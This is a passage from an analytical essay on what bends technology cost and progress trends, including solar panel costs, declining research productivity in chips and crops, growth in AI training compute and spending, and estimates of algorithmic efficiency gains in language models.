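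The formula assumes that constant return. Its factory costs per panel fall by 17% with each doubling of plant size (a power of 0.27), based on a comparison of a 10-megawatt plant with a potential 100-megawatt one. Different versions of the comparison give powers from 0.14 to 0.41. At 0.14, larger plants would explain about two-thirds of the bend. If returns to scale had improved after 2001, the formula would have attributed the extra saving to other changes in factory costs.

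The bend is also uncertain, because the account covers only three dates. Cost estimates range from $22 to $36 a watt for 1980 and from $0.78 to $1.34 for 2012. If the highest estimates for both years are right, cost fell by 9.8% a year before 2001 and 9.6% a year afterwards. The price trend can also bend more sharply than the cost trend. *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies* cites evidence that lower manufacturing costs explain only part of the plunge in panel prices between 2008 and 2013, when prices no longer covered the full cost of production.

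Deployment caused the savings only if more orders led companies to build larger plants or pay for more research, and those plants or research then lowered costs. The cost formula covers only the second step. It can't show whether a company built a large plant because of a subsidy, cheap capital or an expectation that panels would soon become cheaper anyway. Gerarden's work on solar subsidies and the comparison of Chinese cities are better evidence on the first step.

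Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the solar market contributed about 60% of the fall in cost. They reach this figure by adding the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of research, since companies funded roughly half of all research. The estimate assumes that private research lowered costs as effectively as public research, and that market policies caused all of the private research, scale and learning. If private research contributed nothing, the share would be about 30%.

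Some of the savings would have reached solar companies even without a solar boom. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that other industries contributed at most about 23%. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced individual innovations that affected panels and their installation. According to pv magazine, it identified 81, most of them from outside the solar sector. The study counts innovations without weighing how much each one saved, so this finding is compatible with the 23% estimate. In the mixed model, savings from other industries belong to the exogenous time trend unless solar demand prompted the outside work.

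Improvements to solar panels also reduce costs beyond manufacturing. For instance, more efficient panels reduce installation work because fewer are needed for the same power. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* that better hardware lowered both hardware costs and "soft" costs such as installation labour. Better installation methods, permitting and system design contributed only 10 to 15% of the fall in the cost of complete solar systems, according to MIT News.

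Larger plants can't steepen the trend forever. In 2012, 35% of a solar panel's cost depended on plant size, so a plant ten times as large would have made panels only about 16% cheaper. Raising efficiency by a quarter, from 15.2% to 19%, would have made them 20% cheaper.

Such calculations can badly underestimate future progress, because they include only the changes the analyst thinks of. Nemet used his formula to estimate the price in 2050 if the world installed 30 million megawatts of panels, and got $0.63 a watt. The actual price was $0.26 in 2022, with little more than a million megawatts installed. His scenario held the silicon price and yield constant, and his formula left out the other materials, which by 2012 made up half the cost of a panel.

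## Steady trends kept up by growing research effort

In the engineering account of solar panels, research produced more of the savings than factory scale or production experience did. Research effort can speed up or slow down just as production can. It can also hide a bend, because a rise in the number of researchers can offset a fall in what each one achieves and keep the trend over time straight.

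Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report this pattern across many industries, products and companies. Their accounting has two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means the yearly percentage improvement per effective researcher. If growth stays steady while the number of effective researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

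### Chips and crops

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year, a logarithmic rate (ln 2 / 2) equal to 41% in ordinary percentages. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers working on chips rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year.

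The number of "effective researchers" measures research spending. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of dozens of semiconductor companies and divided them by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A budget of $100 million at a wage of $100,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money bought laboratory equipment.

Farm research looks similar. According to an essay in Asterisk magazine, yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues found in a 2017 draft that research effort across the American economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth roughly halved. Böeing and Hünermund (2020) also found falling research productivity when they applied the method outside the United States, according to the blog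 Nintil.

### Why a straight trend needs growing effort

An idea production function relates the rate of progress to research effort and to how far the technology has already come. In its simplest form,

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever, as many growth models assume. If β is positive, every doubling of A multiplies research productivity by 2^(−β). Growth then stays constant only if S rises as fast as A^β, which means

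growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

A steady exponential trend therefore needs exponentially growing effort. The formula also gives β for each case, as the ratio of the two growth rates:

| Case | Growth of performance per year | Growth of effort per year | β | Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.7% | 0.19 | 1.14 times |
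| Crop with the smallest rise in effort | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 | 8 times |
| Crop with the largest rise in effort | 1.5% | 7.9% | 5.3 | about 40 times |

Research productivity fell at a similar annual rate in chips and crops, but for a given amount of progress it fell much less in chips. The annual decline in chips was steep because the technology went through so many doublings. In their draft, Bloom and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth of chip research may explain this steep decline.

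The function also implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors per chip would have risen an estimated 1,100-fold by 2014, compared with roughly three-million-fold at a doubling every two years.

If research effort on chips has been growing at 6.7% a year and that rate halves, growth in transistor numbers eventually halves too. It barely changes at first, because there are still nearly as many researchers as there would have been, but the shortfall widens every year. The slowdown is half complete after about 12 years and 90% complete after about 50.

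| Years after the change | Doubling time if effort growth halves | Doubling time if effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 3.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 50 | 3.6 years | 8.7 years |
| Long run | 4.0 years | Keeps lengthening |

If companies instead dismissed half of their researchers overnight, growth would halve at once. If research effort then grew at 6.7% a year again, the doubling time would gradually return towards two years.

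### Wright's law with research as the input

Adding up the idea production function over time gives a familiar result. Let R be cumulative research, meaning all the effort spent up to a given date, including whatever came before the records begin. When effort has been growing steadily,

A = k × R^(1/β)

where k is a constant. This is Wright's law with research in place of production, and 1/β is its exponent. For chips the exponent is about 5.2, so a doubling of cumulative research multiplies the number of transistors by 36. For the crop with a β of 3 the exponent is a third, and a doubling raises yields by 26%. The land needed per tonne then falls by 21%.

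Bloom and colleagues measure the return per researcher, which must fall as research accumulates if each doubling of cumulative research yields the same return. Under Wright's law, the savings from each additional aircraft shrink for the same reason. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that the return per doubling has changed.

The two laws predict different outcomes for a company that makes more chips every year on a fixed research budget. Its progress continues if progress depends on production, but slows if it depends on research. Production and research both grew for decades in the chip industry, so we can't separate their effects using the long trend alone.

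A more general function raises S to a power λ, which is below 1 if extra researchers add less than the first ones did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this form to AI research. From steady growth rates we can estimate only the ratio β/λ, so the 0.19 for chips could reflect a technology that gets harder to improve, researchers who duplicate each other's work, or both.

### Counting researchers

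In the January 2017 draft, the factor was more than 75 instead of 18, which made research productivity fall by about 10% a year. Another draft gave 25. All three versions used roughly the same doubling of chip density, so the differences come from how Bloom and colleagues counted research effort. With the factor of 75, β would be 0.29 instead of 0.19. The direction of the result stays the same, but the differences make any forecast of how far the trend would slow without more researchers less certain.

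Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of workers in research tripled. They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who only just choose research are less able than the average researcher. In their model, most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education.

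Bloom and colleagues argue in their draft that measuring research effort by spending already corrects for falling ability, because less able people are paid less. They divide spending by an average wage to get the number of "effective" researchers. If that wage also falls when colleges admit more people, the same budget counts as more researchers, and the correction is incomplete. If ability in chip research had fallen at the pace that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, and the spending measure had missed the whole decline, the factor of 18 would shrink to about 11.

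This kind of decline ends once research's share of the workforce stops growing, so Ekerdt and Wu call it transitional. Separating it from permanent diminishing returns makes the long-run growth rate in their models 1.85 times as high. In the simple function above, long-run growth is the growth of effort divided by β, so their correction cuts β almost in half.

### Percentages or fixed amounts

Whether chip research became less productive depends on how progress is measured. Counting transistors instead of percentage growth, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the number of transistors per chip was rising 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues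 that nobody should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 takes more researchers than the first doubling did.

Both results fit the idea production function. With a β of 0.19, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A^(−0.19), while the number of transistors each researcher adds rises as A^0.81. The choice of unit doesn't change the forecast for what happens if research effort slows. Percentages are the right unit for asking what kept the line straight on a logarithmic scale, but they are a poor guide to whether "ideas" in the everyday sense have become scarcer. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues' admission that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

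A criticism that is harder to answer is that Bloom and colleagues measured progress in different units for different fields. For medicine they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. They kept percentage growth for crops, although Guzey and colleagues say yields had also risen in a straight line. If an analyst always picks the unit in which progress looks steady, any rise in effort will look like a fall in research productivity.

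For the whole economy, it matters less whether growth is measured in fixed amounts or percentages. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by fixed amounts instead of fixed percentages, and Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern in American data in *Is Growth Additive?*. But if the annual gain in productivity stayed the same size while effort grew 23-fold, the gain per researcher still fell 23-fold. Philippon notes that additive growth does not necessarily solve the puzzle. Crop yields also grew in a straight line while research effort rose at least sixfold, so the gain per unit of effort fell there too.

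### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each

Economy-wide productivity growth can also slow because of what happens after the research is done, for instance if companies adopt inventions more slowly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked the patents of all American companies over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the relationship between a company's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth left over after accounting for patents declined.

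An earlier version of the study, as Asterisk describes it, found that the average company's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the data varied too much to be sure of any increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled, with breakthroughs defined as patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. But the stock market value of the average patent fell, which Asterisk attributes to markets rewarding the best companies less than they once did.

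Patent counts are an uncertain measure of ideas, and other measures of research output also conflict. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that scientific publications multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs stayed flat. Fort and colleagues still give a good reason to doubt that the problem lies with researchers in the economy as a whole. Their argument is weaker for chips, because transistor counts measure the technology directly. A company that struggles to win customers may sell fewer chips, but that doesn't reduce the number of transistors on each one.

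### Did progress pay for the research?

Nordhaus's objection about reverse causation applies to this accounting too. If transistor numbers had doubled every two years for some outside reason, and companies had spent part of the extra revenue on research, the data could look the same.

That extreme case is implausible for chips, because chips don't shrink their own transistors. More likely, progress raises sales, which fund research, which brings more progress.

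If the loop is real, it can keep a trend straight for a long time. Each doubling of transistor numbers needs about 14% more researchers than the last. Companies that spend a fixed share of revenue on research can afford them as long as each doubling raises revenue by 14% relative to wages. For crops, revenue would have to rise at least eightfold relative to wages with each doubling of yields, so steady progress would depend on public money or on research taking a growing share of revenue.

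## AI training compute and the money behind it

Research effort on chips grew by 6.7% a year for four decades. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies have spent more on it. That makes training compute a good trend to check for bends caused by investment.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) calculates it for AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with about 4.5 billion operations per image each time, for a total of 5 × 10^17. When a paper leaves out such details, analysts multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and a guess at the share of the chips' capacity that was used, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods give results within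 10% of each other.

If the chips stay equally busy, three factors determine the total:

training compute = cost of the chips in use × speed per dollar of chips × length of the run

A longer training run also costs more because it uses the chips for more time. If spending means the cost of the whole run, it already accounts for the run's length, so training compute equals spending times computation per dollar.

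Suppose training compute grows 4 times a year and computation per dollar 1.4 times. Spending must then grow by 4/1.4, or 2.86 times a year, and its share of the logarithmic growth is

ln 2.86 / ln 4 = 76%

Better hardware accounts for the other 24% of the growth in training compute. If spending stopped growing, the slope of the compute trend would drop to 24% of what it was, and the doubling time would increase from six months to about two years.

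This calculation treats the two factors as independent, but they may not be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than the cost of computation falls, so total spending keeps rising. If hardware stopped improving, customers might buy less, which would slow spending too.

### How spending bent the compute trend

Until about 2012, the training compute of well-known AI systems doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. It then began to double every 3.4 months. OpenAI calculated that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase.

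In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found the same bend, though less extreme, in a larger set of 123 systems. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards, not counting a group of exceptionally large models. If hardware kept improving at the earlier pace, it supplied 27% (5.7/21.3) of the later growth, and the other 73% came from using more chips for longer.

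OpenAI's account of the causes is consistent with this. Researchers trained most systems on one to eight graphics processors between 2012 and 2014, and on 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016. Later methods let them split the work among many more chips, which they were willing to pay for. Money alone would not have been enough, because researchers also needed a way to run the extra chips together.

The money bent the compute trend, but earlier progress probably brought in the money, because deep learning had started to produce good results.

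Training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018) replied to OpenAI that experiments growing so fast would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world's annual hardware budget was $1 trillion. If the hardware cost started at $5 million, compute grew tenfold a year and computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, one training run would have needed the whole budget after about six years.

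Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that growth in training compute slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. This figure covers models that were among the ten largest when they came out, excluding two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo. One plausible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Part of the fast growth in the 2010s would then have been a one-time catch-up. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the date of the slowdown is uncertain by almost three years.

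### Growth rates in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Computation per dollar must therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.43 a year, which is close to the dashboard's separate estimate of 1.49 for AI chips since 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, so the cost of the chips in use must have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

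| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips in use | 2.5 times | 57% |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times | 21% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.43 times | 22% |

The first two rows add up to 78%, the share that comes from spending on the whole run, which is close to the 76% in the worked example. In physical terms, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth since 2018 to more chips, a third to longer runs and the rest to faster chips.

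Longer training runs will probably be the first factor to stop adding to growth in training compute. A laboratory that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one started later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, which leading models would reach around 2027 on current trends. If the other two factors kept growing as before, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Laboratories could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

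Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, gave an estimate of cost growth lower than the current one, at 2.8 times a year for the largest models. The two estimates cover different models and dates, so the increase doesn't establish that spending has accelerated. Data on the training of closed models have also been sparse since early 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. These sums cover experiments and serving customers as well as training.

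### A better model with less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and in post-training, developers refine it for particular uses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now perform as well with $20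 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time while competitors were ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the earlier pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 operations. A run of that size takes at least 200,000 processors and would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's stock for three months.

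A change in the mix of inputs can badly distort a trend based on their total. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training, and tripling either brings the same gain in performance. Tripling pre-training compute raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training compute raises it only to 103. An analyst who plots performance against total training compute will see the same gain from about 2% more compute as from nearly three times as much, and may conclude that technical returns have risen sharply.

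The new methods raised technical returns, but much of the improvement that followed came from rapid growth in post-training compute, which was at first too small to affect total compute much. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it goes from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. At that point, tripling it doubles total compute. The plot would therefore steepen for less than a year and then flatten again.

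OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run was smaller. Choosing whether to measure all R&D compute or only final training runs is like choosing whether to count all battery cells or only those for vehicles.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the best-performing models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times as much training compute as it did. If the compute of the largest models had grown 5-fold a year, it would have increased 56-fold over that period. Some companies trained larger models, but those didn't clearly outperform the best smaller ones.

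### What could slow or speed up spending

AI labs pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share.

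Growth may have slowed during 2026. You and Bye note that the combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again, though the reported dates and amounts are too uncertain for an exact comparison. Rapid revenue growth has not brought profits. According to Epoch AI in December 2025, even Anthropic's optimistic projections for that year showed a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, so the company needed investors to cover the difference.

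Investors have so far been willing to fund this growth. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, the chip supplier, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth, but the terms show how much the lending depends on larger companies' credit.

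Those larger companies are also close to the limit of what their operations can fund. Axios reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI calculated in June that five of them were on course to be investing, by the third quarter, more than their operations brought in. To increase investment further, they would have to earn more, borrow or draw on cash reserves.

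AI labs have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled that year. The gain in share accounts for about a fifth of OpenAI's growth on a logarithmic scale. The labs' share can't keep rising indefinitely. If Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the total and their combined share rises by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years.

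After that, growing training compute fourfold each year would require the world's AI investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. That investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three more doublings would take it to about 8%, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

Physical supply limits how quickly spending can add compute. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 as memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. When supply is this tight, some of the extra spending only raises prices, as it did during the solar silicon shortage.

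If investment stopped growing, the compute trend would bend gradually. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, and companies then hold annual chip spending constant while computation per dollar improves 1.4 times a year. If no old chips retire, the stock grows by 93% in the first year, 68% in the second and 56% in the third, and its growth rate eventually settles at 40%. The lag is shorter than for the factory in the earlier example because the old stock is small compared with what companies add each year.

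### Forecasts with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long people need to do the software tasks that the agent completes successfully 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

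The model has three assumptions. The time horizon is a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Those gains follow the idea production function, with computing power for experiments in place of researchers. And laboratories divide R&D compute between experiments and training in constant proportions. In the long run, this gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

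Here γ is the exponent on effective compute, and λ/β is the growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in experimental compute. If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon also halves.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first assumption using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share training methods but differ in compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. γ was 0.454, so doubling training compute made the time horizon 37% longer. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

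The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections as of September 2025, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If returns to compute diminish, for which there is weak evidence, even the one-week milestone at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

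The evidence is weakest for the second assumption. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily, so the record can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed. The two model families provide information about γ but not about whether efficiency gains depend on experiments.

If those efficiency gains came with time instead, the forecast would change a lot. Suppose training compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency grows 3.5 times, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Halving the logarithmic growth of compute would then slow growth in the time horizon by only 26%. The forecast changes less if researchers also contribute to the gains. In that case, the team estimates that halving compute growth would still slow progress by about 45%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware. Such a speedup could make the delays much shorter.

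### Do AI chips follow an experience curve?

If the world's stock of AI computing power triples each year while performance per dollar rises by 49%, the implied Wright's law exponent is 0.363. That is a learning rate of 22%, close to the figures for aircraft and solar panels, so AI computing appears to follow Wright's law. But any two growing series give some learning rate, so the test is whether the growth rates of computing stock and performance per dollar change together.

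Over the short record available, they did not. The table combines quarterly sales estimates from Epoch AI, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 23% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 91% |

Performance per dollar improved slowly while spending tripled, then quickly once spending growth slowed. This is only weak evidence against Wright's law, because the gains came in spurts as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which engineers had designed years earlier. Prices are also an imperfect measure of production costs, because Nvidia's profit margins are large.

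The comparison is cleaner for a single design. Buyers spent about $1.8 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $125 billion in total by the end of 2025, so the running total doubled roughly six times. The price fell by 20% after inflation, or less than 4% per doubling. Counting sales before 2023 would raise that rate a little, and costs may have fallen faster than prices. Still, buyers gained mostly from new designs rather than from the production of more copies of an old one.

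The price of running models has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI reports that the price per token, the small unit of text that models process, fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. Chips improving by 49% a year would account for only about a twofold drop. Smaller models and better software can also lower the price.

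Testing for an experience curve here would require data on companies' costs, rather than their prices, and on the cumulative number of tokens they have processed. Even a straight line could partly reflect customers using more tokens because tokens had become cheaper.

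## Training experiments that separate better methods from bigger inputs

AI researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger inputs by training one model with 2017 methods and another with 2025 methods, using the same amount of training compute for each. Any difference in the results must then come from the methods. Historical price and deployment records rarely allow such a clean comparison.

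### Scaling laws and effective compute

These experiments usually measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict every word. The rest falls as a power of training compute C:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, and A and α are constants. This relation, called a scaling law, has the same form as Wright's law. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for a modern language model in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Each doubling of compute therefore removes about 6% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute.

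Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls by 14% a year. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, the annual fall drops to 7%. This slowdown occurs without the lag in Wright's law because C is the compute for a single training run, not a total accumulated over many years.

Better methods can also lower the loss. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, it triples compute efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, which equals the compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If training compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

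As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains, this definition assumes that a better method shifts the whole scaling line sideways. If the new line is also steeper, the efficiency gain depends on how much compute the model uses, so it can't be expressed as a single number.

### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an added time trend. With model size and the amount of data combined into compute, their equation is roughly

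reducible loss = A × C^(−α) × e^(−α × s × t)

where t is time in years and s is the logarithmic growth rate of compute efficiency. This is the mixed model with training compute in place of cumulative production. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain even half that large directly in their data.

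The equation has the same weakness as other versions of the mixed model. Compute grew while methods improved, so a small error in one estimate can cause a large error in the other. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency doubles. If the analysts' estimate of α is half the true value, they attribute only half of compute's effect to compute and the rest to the time trend. They then divide this inflated trend by an α that is too small, and estimate that efficiency grows 16-fold a year instead of twofold.

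Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives a reason for such errors. Companies choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. A company with better methods may need less data to stay ahead, which makes data look less valuable than it is. Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04 for data, whereas experiments that held methods fixed found about 0.37. Whitfill calculates that, to a first approximation, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

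The bias could also run the other way. If companies with the best methods also have the most data, the fit overstates the effect of data and understates that of methods. Whitfill adds that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and recommends experiments. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's lead authors, calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI. He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different ways of estimating it agree on that much.

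### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual innovations, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute.

They also compared two model designs, the LSTM and the transformer. The older LSTM processes text in order and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once during training. With all the tested innovations combined, a small transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the benefits of some innovations must overlap.

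| Estimate of the gain in compute efficiency | What it covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested | 7.9 times |
| Small runs plus published estimates | Also better data, ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts | 76 times |
| Extrapolation to typical 2023 compute | Tested innovations, mixture of experts, and a better balance of model size and data | 3,360 times |
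| Ho and colleagues | Everything that improved published models | 22,000 times |

Mixture of experts is a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

The jump from 76 to 3,360 arises because the transformer's scaling line is steeper, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its training compute, even if nobody changes the transformer. Changes to the transformer after 2017 made little difference to the exponent.

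The other gain that depends on scale came from a better way to divide training compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule was to use most additional compute for larger models, but researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, the correction and the switch to transformers together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

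The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised technical returns, since each doubling of compute now removes more of the loss. This rise happened only once, and efficiency measured against an LSTM kept growing afterwards because companies used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues find that, for the same sequence of mixture-of-experts models, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

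Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the study to separate the effect of better methods from that of growing compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew. It would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to transformers, so it is closer to a jump than to a steady trend.

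These totals are very uncertain. The largest runs used around 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure extends the fitted lines to more than 100,000 times as many. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines anchored to results from the small runs. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed by the ICML conference gave 6,930. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more stable than the size of the gain.

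### Old recipes with new data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data the same, whereas Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations from different years. A model might use the 2019 recipe with 2025 data, or the 2025 recipe with 2019 data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, so all the models were transformers.

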